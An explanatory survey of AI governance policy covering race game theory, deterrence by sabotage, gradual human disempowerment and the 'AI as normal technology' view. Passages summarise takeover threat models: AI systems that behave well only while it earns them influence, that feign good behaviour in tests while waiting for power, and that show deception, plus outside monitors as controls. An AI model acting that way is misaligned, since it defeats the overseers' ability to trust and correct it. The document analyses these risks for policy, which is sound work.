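The fear of a rival can outweigh a risk that both sides would like to avoid, as an example with invented numbers shows. Two countries each decide whether to race to build superintelligence or halt. Building it first is worth 100 to the winner and −50 to the rival, a loss of control is worth −1,000 to both, and a mutual halt is worth 0. If both race, each has an even chance of winning. Let p be the probability that somebody loses control, assumed for now to be the same whether one country races or both do.

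If both countries race, each can expect a payoff of (1 − p) × (0.5 × 100 − 0.5 × 50) − 1,000p, or 25 − 1,025p. That is better than a mutual halt only if p is below 25/1,025, or about 2.4%. But a country that halts while its rival races can expect −50 − 950p, which is worse than joining the race unless a loss of control is certain.

| Chance of losing control | Both race | Race alone | Halt while the rival races | Both halt |
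|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 14.75 | 89 | −59.5 | 0 |
| 5% | −26.25 | 45 | −97.5 | 0 |
| 20% | −180 | −120 | −240 | 0 |

At a 5% risk of catastrophe, each country does better by racing whatever the other does, yet if both race, they end up worse off than if both had halted. In this prisoner's dilemma, each side has a reason to break a promise to halt, so the promise needs enforcement. Above about 9.1%, even racing alone is worse than a mutual halt, so a country would keep its promise if it felt sure the other was doing the same, and inspections might be enough. An agreement would therefore be much easier to maintain if both governments believed the risk was high.

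The assumption that p is the same with one racer or two is doubtful, since two racers may neglect safety more than one would. If the risk with one racer is half the risk with two, racing is the better response to a racing rival only when the risk with two racers is below about 13.6%.

Aschenbrenner would reject the assumption of even odds. If the United States had a 90% chance of winning, racing would be better for it than a mutual halt as long as the risk of losing control was below about 7.8%. But its rival's expected payoff from the race would be −35 even with no risk of losing control. A comfortable lead for one country therefore gives the other a strong motive to stop the race by any means it has.

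### Deterrence by sabotage

*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, recommends a policy based on deterrence. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit, Schmidt used to run Google, and Wang founded the data company Scale AI. The paper argues that a state's bid for superintelligence endangers its rivals whether the state loses control of the system or keeps it. On this view, the rivals will try to disable the project, and a state that expects this has little reason to begin. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang call the arrangement Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the mutual assured destruction of the Cold War, and believe it already describes relations between the leading AI powers.

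The sabotage would escalate in steps. Spies would first find out what a rival was building. Insiders or hackers could then secretly corrupt its data or degrade a training run so that the finished model performed poorly. The next steps would be open cyberattacks on cooling systems or power plants, then physical attacks on data centers, and finally wider hostilities. Hendrycks and colleagues think physical attacks would probably be unnecessary. They also doubt that a state could protect itself by building underground, which would take three to five times as long, cost vastly more, and still leave the project exposed to hackers and insiders.

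They want governments to keep this vulnerability on purpose, as the United States and the Soviet Union did in 1972 when they agreed to limit missile defenses. Governments would make the steps of escalation clear to each other, place large data centers far from cities, and avoid fortifying them. They would also accept inspections, so that nobody attacks a data center that only serves consumers.

Hendrycks and colleagues reject a voluntary moratorium because militaries want the very abilities that would trigger it, and because a treaty without verification or the threat of force would be ineffective. The second objection does not apply to the draft treaty that MIRI published eight months later, which provides for both. They also reject an American "Manhattan Project" to build superintelligence, which the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission has suggested, because China could watch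 the site by satellite and would respond before the project succeeded. They fear that without coordination, leaders might accept a double-digit percentage chance of losing control rather than fall behind. By comparison, the physicist Arthur Compton would accept at most a three-in-a-million chance that the first atomic test would ignite the atmosphere.

Deterrence depends first on states being able to see their rivals' AI projects. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025), a study from MIRI's Technical Governance Team, points out that a state must be able to detect and stop a rival's project before it gives the rival a decisive advantage. Security at AI projects would have to be strong enough to keep out terrorists but weak enough to let rival governments in. Leading projects are easy to find while they need many thousands of chips, but better algorithms could make them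 harder to find. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest that AI inspectors might one day check a site's code and report only whether it complied, without revealing its secrets.

A second difficulty is deciding what should provoke an attack. The step Hendrycks and colleagues most fear is fully autonomous AI research, in which AI systems design their successors. Unlike a missile launch, which everyone can recognize, this could come gradually, as a company automates a little more of its work each month. One government might see ordinary progress where another saw a bid for superintelligence. Inspections would help only if both had agreed beforehand on what would provoke an attack.

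Secrecy creates another problem, because a government that thinks its failed training run was an accident will try again. Training runs fail for many innocent reasons, which Hendrycks and colleagues see as useful cover for a saboteur. But they also ask states to make their general readiness to sabotage well known, and that might deter a rival even if it could not trace a particular failure to anyone.

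Sabotage could also lead to war. In the 5% row of the table, a country's expected payoff from joining the race is −26.25. Suppose sabotage were certain to stop the rival's project, leaving both countries with 0, but carried some risk of a war as bad as losing control. It would be better than racing only if that risk were below about 2.6%. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) adds that deterrence would become dangerously unstable if projects grew resistant to cyberattacks and other sabotage, because missile strikes would be the only remaining threat. The paper still treats deterrence as promising, especially if there were strong evidence that a catastrophe or a rival's decisive advantage was near, but predicts that it would slow AI development rather than stop it for good. Hendrycks and colleagues do not expect the standoff to last for decades either.

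### Joint projects and MIRI's four scenarios

A joint project would give rivals a share in the system and so less reason to attack. Supporters often compare the idea to CERN, the particle physics laboratory that European states run together. In an older precedent, the Baruch Plan of 1946, the United States proposed putting dangerous nuclear activities under an international authority, but the Soviet Union refused. In *Multinational AGI Consortium* (2023), Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis proposed a single institution with the exclusive right to develop advanced AI. Its member states would ban such work everywhere else and share the benefits. Hendrycks and colleagues observe that policymakers have shown less interest in this idea than in a national project.

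The proposal requires a good deal of trust, because each partner would learn from the other's researchers and could use that knowledge in a secret project. Someone would also have to decide what the finished system did. Sharing control would not by itself make the system easier to align. In the two-country example, if each partner received half the winner's 100 and neither lost anything, a joint project would beat a mutual halt only when the chance of losing control was below about 4.8%. The main safety benefit would be that the partners, with no competitor to outrun, could wait until the risk was that low.

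Barnett and Scher mention a joint project as one possible way to resume development after a halt. They compare four scenarios for how governments might respond to advanced AI. In "Off Switch and Halt", countries first build the means to stop AI development everywhere and later use them. In the "US National Project", the American government races to build superintelligence and establish control over AI worldwide. "Light-Touch" leaves development to companies, much as in 2025, and "Threat of Sabotage" resembles MAIM. They rate each scenario for four dangers:

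| Scenario | Loss of control | Misuse | War | Harmful lock-in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Off Switch and Halt | Low | Low | Low | Medium |
| US National Project | High | Low | High | High |
| Light-Touch | High | High | Medium | Medium |
| Threat of Sabotage | Medium | Low | High | Medium |

"Lock-in" means that the world gets stuck with harmful values or conditions, such as a permanent global dictatorship. The ratings are judgments by Barnett and Scher, who favor a halt, and follow mainly from how the scenarios are defined. Barnett and Scher list the difficulty of achieving a halt as a disadvantage but do not count it in the ratings. A reader who thinks a halt has a one in ten chance might therefore accept every rating and still put more effort into making another scenario safer.

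Barnett and Scher expect the scenarios to overlap. To make sabotage reliable, countries may need to watch each other so closely that the result looks like an Off Switch. They want governments to build the monitoring and legal powers needed for a halt now, even if governments have not decided to use them.

### Would the first builder dominate?

Of these policies, only a halt could make sense without the shared premise. If a misaligned superintelligence would kill everyone, the case for a halt does not depend on how much power an obedient one would give its owner. If a second-place country can live safely with the winner, racing loses most of its appeal and bombing a data center becomes hard to justify. In the two-country example, cutting the values of victory and defeat to 20 and −10 lowers the acceptable risk for joint racing from 2.4% to 0.5%.

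Nobody has built a superintelligence, so the evidence is indirect. MIRI estimated that the nearest Chinese company was about six months behind, a much smaller gap than the one to three years in Aschenbrenner's main comparison. A six-month lead would be decisive only if AI improved as rapidly as he thinks possible. Aschenbrenner also warns that China could steal what it needed. If he is right, the United States cannot expect to keep an advantage without far better security.

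A national project that leads in AI must also turn that lead into power over other countries, which Barnett and Scher list as a separate challenge. New weapons need factories, materials and testing, whereas the coalition that defeated Iraq had weapons its soldiers already knew how to use. Aschenbrenner concedes that these needs could slow things down, but thinks superhuman hacking alone might be enough to shut down a military with older technology.

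Nuclear weapons make a decisive strategic advantage harder to achieve. Hendrycks and colleagues distinguish "subnuclear dominance", which lets a state push its rivals around but leaves their nuclear deterrent intact, from a "strategic monopoly", which also overcomes the deterrent. Only a strategic monopoly is decisive. To get one, a country would have to be confident of destroying or intercepting nearly every enemy missile, since a handful that got through could kill millions of people.

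The atomic bomb is a partial historical test of the idea of decisive advantage. The United States had the bomb four years before the Soviet Union and did not use that time to stop the Soviet program. A believer in decisive advantage can reply that a superintelligence, unlike a bomb, could help its owner invent the means to keep rivals from catching up. The reply is reasonable, but it assumes that the owner is willing to use those means and still controls the system.

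### What Washington and Beijing are doing

The Trump administration published its AI Action Plan, *Winning the Race*, in July 2025. Its goal is unchallenged US technological dominance, and it calls for fewer regulatory obstacles, more data centers and power plants, exports of American AI to allies, and tighter enforcement of chip export controls. Its stated premise is that the country with the largest AI ecosystem will set global standards and gain broad economic and military benefits. This claim is much weaker than Aschenbrenner's, and someone who thought superintelligence impossible could support the whole plan.

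Aschenbrenner expected the American government to run its own project to build human-level AI by 2027 or 2028, according to the Stanford Digital Economy Lab (2024). Dubach's retrospective, *Aschenbrenner's Receipts*, finds Aschenbrenner's forecasts more convincing on computing and energy than on politics. In Dubach's view, commercial deals and looser export controls did not fit the security response Aschenbrenner had predicted.

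China's public statements put more weight on cooperation. In July 2025, Premier Li Qiang proposed a world organization for cooperation on AI. The "AI Plus" plan, which the State Council issued the next month, focuses on spreading AI through industry and public services. These documents are weak evidence that Beijing is trying to win the race Aschenbrenner describes, though they do not rule out a secret effort to build superintelligence.

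In September 2026, Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met in Washington and agreed on a regular dialogue about AI and a channel for reporting AI incidents to each other. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the American announcement, which refers to a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", and the Chinese one, which refers to an "AI Dialogue". Trump uses "super intelligence" as a new name for AI in general, so the American name does not show that either government expects superintelligence in the sense used by Bostrom or MIRI. According to Mint's *US-China AI hotline*, China's foreign ministry said only that it respects the American wording.

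The White House gave no starting date for the incident channel. The Greek outlet InfoCom's *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ* (2026) notes that it also did not specify which incidents would count or what each side would tell the other. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, the technology analyst Paul Triolo suggests that a likely trigger would be an autonomous AI agent breaking into computer systems in either country. He adds that both governments would first have to make their own companies report serious incidents. Under a policy of deterrence, such a channel could keep one side from mistaking an escaped agent for deliberate sabotage, but it would do little against an AI takeover with no earlier failed attempts.

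Talks continued in November. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the two countries expected to exchange good practices for testing advanced models before release, according to *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026) from the Russian state outlet Sputnik. Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on November 19. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) reports that Bessent said afterwards the leaders had agreed that people should always take part in military decisions made with AI, and that AI should not carry out major military actions on its own. Trump told NBC that both leaders favored at least minimal safeguards. When asked what these would be, he said they had not gone into definitions, according to the Romanian article *Trump a dezvăluit ce a discutat cu Xi Jinping între patru ochi*. None of these statements limits how capable a model either country may build.

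Meanwhile, the United States and China continued to compete over chips. Days before the Shenzhen meeting, the United States tightened its restrictions on China's access to AI technology, and China's Commerce Ministry threatened countermeasures. NDTV's *Xi Jinping Leans On Trump As China Seeks To Contain Chip War* reports that Bessent's own department had helped draft the restrictions.

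## Protecting human roles against gradual disempowerment

Sabotage, export controls and a treaty against superintelligence all target the few organizations that might build an overwhelmingly powerful AI system. Gradual disempowerment could happen without such a system, as companies, governments and private citizens hand work to AI one task at a time, usually for sensible reasons. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that this could end in a permanent catastrophe even if AI improves in small steps and AI systems never coordinate to seize power.

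### Why institutions depend on people

Kulveit and colleagues start by asking why economies, states and cultures serve human interests at all, even imperfectly. One reason is deliberate control: people vote, protest and choose what to buy. Another is that these systems have always needed people to take part in order to work, a dependence that is easy to overlook because every society has had it. A company needs workers, a government needs taxpayers, officials and soldiers, and a song or a religion needs people who want to pass it on. Whoever runs such a system therefore has to keep enough people alive, trained and willing to cooperate.

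Kulveit and colleagues use taxes as their main example. A state funded by taxes on its citizens' labour has a practical reason to educate them, look after their health and listen when they threaten to stop working. The researchers argue that a state funded mainly by taxes on AI profits would have little incentive to make sure that citizens were represented.

Suppose a government collects 100 units of revenue a year, 80 from people's wages and purchases and 20 from AI companies. A general strike that halves the amount from people would cut its revenue by 40%. If twenty years later it collects 300 units, with only 30 from people, the same strike would cut its revenue by 5%. Citizens could still vote, and they may be richer than before, but they would have lost most of their ability to back their votes by threatening the government's revenue.

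Rentier states, which get much of their income from oil or other natural resources, offer a partial comparison. Many give their citizens little say in government. But Norway was a democracy before it found oil and has remained one, so a government's source of income doesn't fully determine how it treats people. Rich democracies also support pensioners and disabled people who will never work again. Voting and moral conviction may protect people who have no economic leverage, or these groups may be safe because their working relatives have some. Nobody has seen a society in which almost everyone is economically unnecessary, so the existing evidence can't separate the two explanations.

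The same reasoning applies to force. A ruler who orders an attack on a crowd needs soldiers to obey, and they sometimes refuse. In culture, AI systems could write most of what people read and become many people's closest companions. Ideas would then spread because they suit AI systems or hold people's attention, and it would matter less whether people find them worth repeating.

Competition drives gradual disempowerment. Once machines are better and cheaper than human managers, a firm that keeps its managers loses business to firms that replace them. Ministries and armies face similar pressure from their rivals. Kulveit and colleagues add that institutions already reward some conduct that harms people, such as selling addictive products. AI systems could follow those incentives more effectively than human employees, who get tired, have scruples and can alert journalists.

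### How a loss in one system weakens the others

Kulveit and colleagues argue that it may be hard to use one system to defend another, such as when voters tell the state to protect them from losing their jobs to AI. They expect companies that profit from replacing workers to use their growing wealth to influence both policy and public opinion, and favourable policy to make those companies wealthier still. AI would also give governments new ways of shaping what citizens believe and do, which could make it harder for them to organize.

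A remedy can also shift the problem elsewhere. If the state taxes AI companies and pays everyone an income, people can live without working, but they then rely on a government that no longer needs them. It could cut the payments or attach conditions to them, and people could not stop it by striking.

It is uncertain how badly gradual disempowerment would end. In a mild version, people live comfortably while controlling an ever smaller share of the world's resources. In what Kulveit and colleagues call absolute disempowerment, people can no longer secure even their basic needs. They think extinction is plausible because human life takes a lot of land, energy and food, which an economy run by and for machines could put to other uses. This part of their argument is less detailed than the early steps. A state that no longer has reasons to look after people doesn't necessarily have a reason to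 starve them, and feeding everyone might take only a tiny share of a very productive economy's output. Their conclusion depends on competition for resources being so intense that people wouldn't get even that share.

### Christiano's slow catastrophe

Part of the idea goes back to *What failure looks like*, a 2019 essay by the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano. He distinguishes goals that people can easily measure from goals that they can't. A campaign can use trial and error to find ways of persuading Bob to vote for Alice, but nobody can use it to help Bob work out whether electing her would bring about the society he wants. Machine learning makes measurable goals much easier to pursue, so society gets more and more of what it measures. In his scenario, the police reduce complaints at first by preventing crime, and eventually by hiding their failures and intimidating the people who complain.

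For a while people notice such problems and correct them with better measures and ad hoc restrictions. Then the corrections become too complicated for human reasoning, and people leave them to AI too. Christiano thinks there may never be a moment when everyone agrees that things have gone wrong. People would be getting richer, and the forces taking control away from them would look much like ordinary corporate lobbying. Some states might "really put on the brakes", but he expects them to fall behind economically and militarily.

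The essay also describes a sudden catastrophe, which the gradual loss of control makes possible. Some AI systems might seek influence for its own sake and behave well only while good behaviour brings them more of it. Once society relies on them heavily, a war or a serious cyberattack could give them a chance to stop cooperating, and so many automated systems would fail together that people could not recover. In an interview with the podcast AXRP (2021), Christiano said people could not simply take the work back because they would have no alternative to the AI systems, and the systems could stop them.

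Christiano describes what he expects if people fail to solve alignment. Kulveit and colleagues think that solving it would not be enough to prevent disempowerment, because a perfectly obedient system will still help its owner dismiss workers, lobby ministers and outcompete firms that employ people. On Christiano's account, better alignment research could prevent most of the damage. Kulveit and colleagues' argument implies that governments also have to change the incentives of the people who give the orders.

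### Measures to preserve human influence

Kulveit and colleagues propose measuring human influence, limiting AI's influence, and strengthening people's ability to steer society. Most of these measures would interrupt a particular part of the process of gradual disempowerment.

| Measure | What it would interrupt |
|---|---|
| Tracking who makes major corporate decisions, who creates popular culture, and how complex laws have become | Nothing directly, but it could reveal the loss while people can still act |
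| Requiring human oversight of critical decisions and limiting AI autonomy in some fields | The replacement of people in positions of authority |
| Restricting AI systems' ownership of assets and their part in markets | The growth of wealth that no person controls |
| Taxing AI revenue progressively, to support people and subsidize human work | The loss of people's income and the cost advantage of replacing them |
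| Cultural norms against AI that is too autonomous or unaccountable | The spread of attitudes that make replacement seem normal |
| Faster and more representative democratic procedures | The weakening of voting as a means of control |
| Requiring AI output to be understandable in law, science and administration | The growth of institutions too complex for people to steer |
| AI delegates that argue for individual people's interests | The disadvantage of slow human negotiators among fast machines |

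Kulveit and colleagues describe the limits on AI influence mostly as "stopgaps". Such limits give up some of the benefits of AI, and the larger those benefits are, the more tempting it is to evade the limits. Suppose a law reserves a job for a person who costs $50 an hour. An employer who breaks the law saves $10 an hour if an AI system costs $40, and $48 if it costs $2. If only one country enforces such a law, its firms also lose customers abroad, so Kulveit and colleagues think the limits would need international coordination.

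A tax on AI revenue would support people's incomes, but it would also make the government more dependent on AI profits. "Gradual Disempowerment" argues that a government in that position is likely to stop caring about representing its citizens. The design of the tax may therefore matter as much as the rate. If citizens held shares in AI companies directly, a hostile government would have to confiscate them, which is harder than reducing a yearly payment. Shareholders would still need courts that enforce their rights.

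AI delegates would keep people competitive by giving each of them a fast and capable representative. But it would be hard for people to know whether their delegates were doing their jobs well. Christiano's essay describes investors who try to use their wealth to change the world and end up surrounded by advisers who manipulate them into thinking they have succeeded. Requiring delegates to explain themselves in terms people understand would help, but it would also reduce the speed that was the reason for having them.

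Measuring human influence costs much less than the other measures and commits nobody to a restriction, which makes it a form of preparatory governance. It would be most useful if governments decided in advance how they would respond to a given reading. No one yet knows how small the human share of decisions could become before people could no longer win it back. Kulveit and colleagues also want research into aligning a whole civilization, including its institutions and AI systems, rather than one system at a time. They present all their proposals as ways to slow or avert gradual disempowerment, but say that "no one has a concrete plausible plan" for stopping it.

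A more radical set of proposals would sacrifice efficiency to keep humans in control. In *Policy Myopia as a Mechanism of Gradual Disempowerment in Post-AGI Governance*, Sahoo (2026) argues that governments tend to focus on visible crises and neglect slow structural dangers. Each crisis draws experts and money away from prevention, and officials hand more decisions to AI because deliberation looks slow, which leaves them less able to judge those decisions. Sahoo would give prevention agencies constitutionally protected budgets that could not be diverted to emergencies. He would also require human deliberation for some important decisions, even where an AI system would decide better, because people lose the ability to govern if they never practise it. Finally, he would limit corporate political speech and the movement of capital so that a failure in the economy did not spread to politics.

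In Sahoo's simulation, institutions without safeguards lose the capacity to recover within 15 to 20 years. With standard safeguards, such as procedures for contesting automated decisions, this takes 25 to 35 years. These figures come from a simple set of equations and don't predict how long a real government would last. They do illustrate how a safeguard could work for decades and still only postpone the loss, a possibility that a regulator would want to rule out.

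### Whether a gradual danger calls for gradual regulation

Many people infer that ordinary regulation suits a slow catastrophe. Companies would introduce AI openly over many years, so lawmakers could learn from what happened and correct mistakes. They could also regulate a model according to its role. A model that sorts a company's mail needs few rules, while one that runs the company might need many, or a ban. The European Union's AI Act works partly in this way, setting stricter duties for riskier uses. On this view, nobody has to stop training more capable models, because the danger comes from the roles people give them.

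The mechanism supports only part of that inference. It implies that rules about the use of AI matter, and that a treaty covering only training would miss much of the problem. But regulating individual uses works best when someone can identify a harmful one. As with incident reports, there may be none to identify, because the harm comes from many uses combined.

Waiting is also risky, because the state that will have to act is one of the institutions people are losing influence over. If lawmakers postpone protections until the damage is obvious, the companies they want to restrain may by then fund most of the state's budget. So the scenario gives a reason to adopt some safeguards early and make them hard to repeal, an approach closer to constitutional reform than to trial and error.

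Some people argue that preventing gradual disempowerment would be harder than halting AI development, because far more organizations would have to hold back and all of them would gain from cheating. On this view, anyone who doubts that governments can agree to stop building better AI should doubt even more that they can agree not to use it. But partial success is worth more in preventing disempowerment. MIRI thinks one undetected superintelligence project could be fatal, whereas a country that keeps human judges still has them even if its neighbour doesn't. How long the country can keep them depends on how large the advantage of automation becomes, and Kulveit and colleagues expect it to become very large.

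Slowing AI development would help under this threat model too. It would give institutions time to adapt and researchers time to look for the missing plan, and machines would be able to do fewer human jobs in the meantime. People who fear gradual disempowerment can therefore support a cap on training computation, though the cap would have to come with rules on how AI is used.

People who mainly fear a sudden takeover sometimes worry that the gradual scenario undermines their case. They argue that if the public expects modest dangers first and overwhelming ones perhaps twenty years later, it will assume there is time to sort things out and will tolerate development at whatever pace the technology allows. This is a reasonable prediction about public opinion, though they offer no evidence for it from surveys or experiments. It also fits poorly with the argument of Kulveit and colleagues, who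 give no assurance that anyone will find a solution in time. Incremental change can be fast, and some readers of their paper think the process could take as little as five or ten years.

### Whether societies would notice and resist

Kulveit and colleagues expect people to have trouble coordinating against their own displacement. Jedlička (2026), a philosopher at the Czech Academy of Sciences, thinks they underestimate how much people would fight back. His critique of gradual scenarios, *Why do we need social singularity?*, uses their paper and Kasirzadeh's accumulative scenario as its main examples. He argues that both treat technology as the driver of history and people as onlookers. He also argues that they include only feedback loops that make matters worse, whereas real societies also produce feedback that slows or reverses a change.

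One source of such feedback is how people interpret events, because they act on their beliefs and can thereby change the outcome. A rumour that a bank will fail can start the run that ruins it, and a prediction that AI will disempower people may lead to protests, strikes and laws that prevent it. Jedlička calls a sufficiently large reaction of this kind a "social singularity", an abrupt change in society caused by the expectation of advanced AI, possibly long before the AI exists.

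His historical examples include the Luddites, who broke textile machines in England in 1811 and 1812, and the Swing Riots of the 1830s, in which farm workers destroyed threshing machines. He also mentions the 2023 strike in which the Writers Guild of America demanded rules on the use of AI. Many of the workers AI now threatens are skilled professionals, who may organize more effectively than textile workers could.

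These cases make it hard to believe that everyone would submit quietly. They are weaker evidence that resistance would succeed, and Jedlička himself says the direct effects of the machine-breaking were often short-lived. The Luddites' descendants eventually did well because the new industries needed workers, whereas Kulveit and colleagues' argument is about what happens when industries don't need them. Strikes also lose force as employers need people less. Resistance probably has to come while human labour still matters if it is going to work.

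Jedlička also objects to the assumption that AI would spread in much the same way everywhere. The European Union has strong labour protections, the Chinese Communist Party controls both companies and public debate, and the United States regulates lightly. He expects these differences to produce different futures, and conflict within countries between people who live off the AI economy and people it has pushed out. Differences between countries could save some human institutions, or they could create competition that makes those institutions harder to protect. The outcome depends on whether a cautious country can remain secure and tolerably rich.

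He concludes that some paths may still end in disempowerment, and he warns against assuming that society will correct itself just because it has done so before. He also suggests that redistribution and protected roles might prevent violent conflict over AI. A government could therefore adopt several of Kulveit and colleagues' measures because it expects people to rebel, even if it doubts that they would ever lose control quietly.

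### Who would end up with the power

Other critics accept that AI could weaken most people's influence but doubt that humanity as a whole would lose control. They argue that AI systems would still have owners. If companies run by AI make enormous profits, shareholders can spend them, and if a government wastes the profits while its citizens starve, opposition politicians can easily campaign against it. On this view, power would probably become extremely concentrated among a few people. Humanity would lose control altogether only if AI systems disobeyed their owners, which would be the familiar kind of AI takeover.

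Defenders of the gradual scenario reply that ownership already gives many people little control. Most shareholders don't know what their companies are doing, and a chief executive who sees that a profitable practice is harmful may be unable to stop it without losing to competitors. They add that gradual disempowerment can make a takeover easier, since people who depend on AI for defence, information and food would find it hard to resist.

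The disagreement depends largely on what good AI advisers could do. The critics think that well-aligned AI would help people solve the problem. If every person had an obedient and very capable adviser, it could warn its user that current trends would leave them powerless, and suggest an agreement to prevent this. Defenders answer that intelligent advisers don't always solve collective problems. Two countries in an arms race might each have a brilliant AI diplomat and still fail to reach a settlement, because each diplomat is also better at deceiving the other and at making credible threats. An adviser also has to work with what its user wants, so if someone prefers not to think about the long term, it will help them avoid doing so.

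What governments should do depends on which side of this dispute is right. If the danger is a small group of people controlling obedient AI, the most useful measures are competition law, wide ownership of AI companies, and limits on what police and armies may automate. If owners would lose control as well, wider ownership would not prevent that loss, and governments would have to limit how far anyone can hand decisions to AI.

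People also disagree about whether disempowerment would be bad. In a comment on Kulveit's 2025 forum post *Gradual Disempowerment*, Matthew Barnett (a different person from Scher's co-author) compares humanity to the aristocracy, which lost influence as the industrial revolution made societies richer. Few people now regret that, and he argues that a peaceful decline in human power could likewise be good from an impartial point of view.

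The comparison assumes that something of value takes humanity's place. When the aristocracy declined, power passed to other people, whose lives matter. If AI systems have no experiences, a world they run for their own purposes could be worth very little, however rich it became. Aristocrats also kept their legal rights and could find work, while people in an automated economy might have neither rights nor jobs. Barnett's argument is strongest if AI systems can live good lives and people keep enough resources to do the same. Someone who expects both conditions to hold would want laws that guarantee people a decent life, and would see less reason to reserve jobs and offices for humans.

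## Resilience and ordinary regulation for AI as a normal technology

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, expect people to stay in control of AI for as far ahead as anyone can usefully plan. In *AI as Normal Technology*, written for the Knight First Amendment Institute in 2025, they compare AI to electricity and the internet, which transformed society over decades while people decided how to use them. Continued human control is their median expectation, and they admit they could be wrong. Because they expect it, they ask governments for stronger defences and ordinary regulation, and they oppose most attempts to restrict powerful AI to a few organisations.

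### Why they expect people to keep control

Narayanan and Kapoor think AI's economic effects will arrive only as fast as people adopt it. A laboratory can invent a better model in months, but then companies have to build products with it, workers have to learn to use them, and organizations have to restructure around them. Electricity did little for productivity for nearly 40 years after Thomas Edison opened his first central power station, because the gains came only when factory owners redesigned whole factories around production lines. Adoption is even slower where mistakes are dangerous. The software company Epic built a tool for predicting sepsis that did well in internal tests but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics for sepsis, so its test results partly reflected what doctors had already concluded.

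Narayanan and Kapoor also think people can control AI without solving alignment. They accept that AI will probably become more capable indefinitely, but they distinguish capability from power, which they define as the ability to change one's environment. A system that can plan a bank transfer can't make one until somebody connects it to an account. MIRI expects a sufficiently capable system to gain power whatever its owners intend, which is why alignment matters so much in MIRI's argument. Narayanan and Kapoor would intervene earlier, by limiting how much power people give to capable systems.

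Most of the tools Narayanan and Kapoor propose come from older fields. Security engineers give each program only the access it needs, and stock exchanges halt trading automatically when prices swing too far. Companies could also audit AI systems, make their actions reversible, and use simple, reliable programs to watch more capable ones. Narayanan and Kapoor don't want a person to approve every action, because that person would soon approve everything without checking, or the firm would lose business to a less careful competitor. Kulveit and colleagues would say that competition threatens the milder forms of supervision too. Narayanan and Kapoor think badly controlled AI will make too many mistakes to be good business. That argument doesn't address gradual disempowerment, which is a worry about systems that work well without supervision.

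Control would be much harder if AI became far better than people at everything that matters. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to be far better at only a few tasks, such as chess, where speed of calculation decides the result. They predict that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained teams of people at forecasting events like elections, or at persuading people to act against their own interests. By 2026, critics could point out that language models already forecast better than the median member of the public, though still not as well as the best human forecasters.

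A robot told to fetch paperclips as quickly as possible might ignore traffic laws or steal, but Narayanan and Kapoor argue that its owner would switch it off long before anyone put it in charge of a factory. This argument doesn't apply to a system that behaves well in tests because it is waiting for more power. They acknowledge that leading models have already shown some deception, but they consider it an important yet ordinary engineering problem. They argue that developers can examine the inside of a model, that better AI also makes deception easier to detect, and that defences outside the model remain if detection fails. MIRI thinks a superintelligence would defeat all of these safeguards.

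If people keep control of AI, the gravest harms come from what they and their companies choose to do with it. These harms include mass surveillance, inequality, job losses in particular occupations, and the decline of the free press. They resemble Kasirzadeh's accumulative risk, but Narayanan and Kapoor say their concern is "simply about the current path of capitalism", and they doubt that these harms would end civilization.

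### What they want governments to do

A government can try to prevent a harm, make someone pay for it afterwards, or prepare society to absorb it. Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that regulators can identify most AI harms before people use the systems, so they put resilience first. They use fraudulent emails as an example. A model that writes a persuasive message cannot know whether its user is selling shoes or stealing passwords, and a model that refused every such request would be useless to honest people. Spam filters, safer browsers and staff training work whoever wrote the message. They divide the measures that build resilience into four groups:

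- **Broad social protection** for institutions that AI may weaken, such as the free press and fair labour markets.
- **The groundwork for later action**, including research on risks, technical staff in government, international cooperation, and transparency rules for developers.
- **Defences that help whatever AI becomes**, such as early warning systems, incident reporting, and legal protection for whistleblowers and researchers.
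- **Spreading out AI and its oversight**, through competition, open release of models, wide access for defenders, and several regulators instead of one.

"AI as Normal Technology" acknowledges that the last group of policies could make a superintelligence harder to control. It advises governments to pursue them cautiously for now and be ready to change course. This advice is hard to follow for open models, because nobody can recall a model that thousands of people have downloaded.

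Their other proposals follow from the same premises. If nobody can predict the harms, governments should find out what is happening, for example by paying for research into how criminals use AI, about which little is known. If harms arise where companies use AI, the regulator for that industry should usually deal with them. Narayanan and Kapoor point to self-driving cars, where Cruise took more risks than its competitor Waymo, lost its licence and fell behind. They admit that neither customers nor regulators punished social media companies in time, because researchers still dispute how much harm the companies' recommendation algorithms do.

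If the benefits of AI depend on adoption, governments have to promote it. A 2000 US law gave electronic signatures legal force, which made people willing to sign contracts online. Narayanan and Kapoor want similar legal clarity for AI, along with training for workers and a more reliable electricity grid. They would also strengthen social safety nets and consider taxing AI companies to fund journalism and the arts.

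"AI as Normal Technology" rejects nonproliferation policies, including export controls, licences to build powerful models and bans on open ones, because many organizations already know how to build such models and falling costs keep adding to their number. A nonproliferation policy also fails all at once if someone steals a model or finds a cheaper way to train one. While it lasts, it leaves many products dependent on a few models, so one flaw can affect them all, much as computer worms in the 2000s spread through millions of machines running Microsoft Windows.

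### Against compromise and probabilities of catastrophe

Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that compromise policies will work for someone who isn't sure which expectation is right. Some measures, such as transparency, need no compromise because they help in either case. Others help if one expectation is right but do harm if the other is. For example, if a government licensed five companies to build the most powerful models, people who fear superintelligence would worry that any of the five could cause a disaster, while people who fear monopoly would worry that the five would act as a cartel.

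"AI as Normal Technology" also rejects cost-benefit calculations that rest on probabilities of catastrophe. An insurer can estimate the chance of a car accident from past accidents, and a poker player can calculate the odds from the rules. There are no comparable records or rules for AI catastrophe, and forecasters' estimates differ by orders of magnitude. A policy that halved the risk of an event that would kill 8 billion people would save 400 million lives on average if the risk were 10%, but only 400,000 if it were 0.01%. The result therefore depends mostly on the forecaster's opinion of the risk. The effect of the policy is also uncertain, and a restriction might increase the risk if it weakened society's defences.

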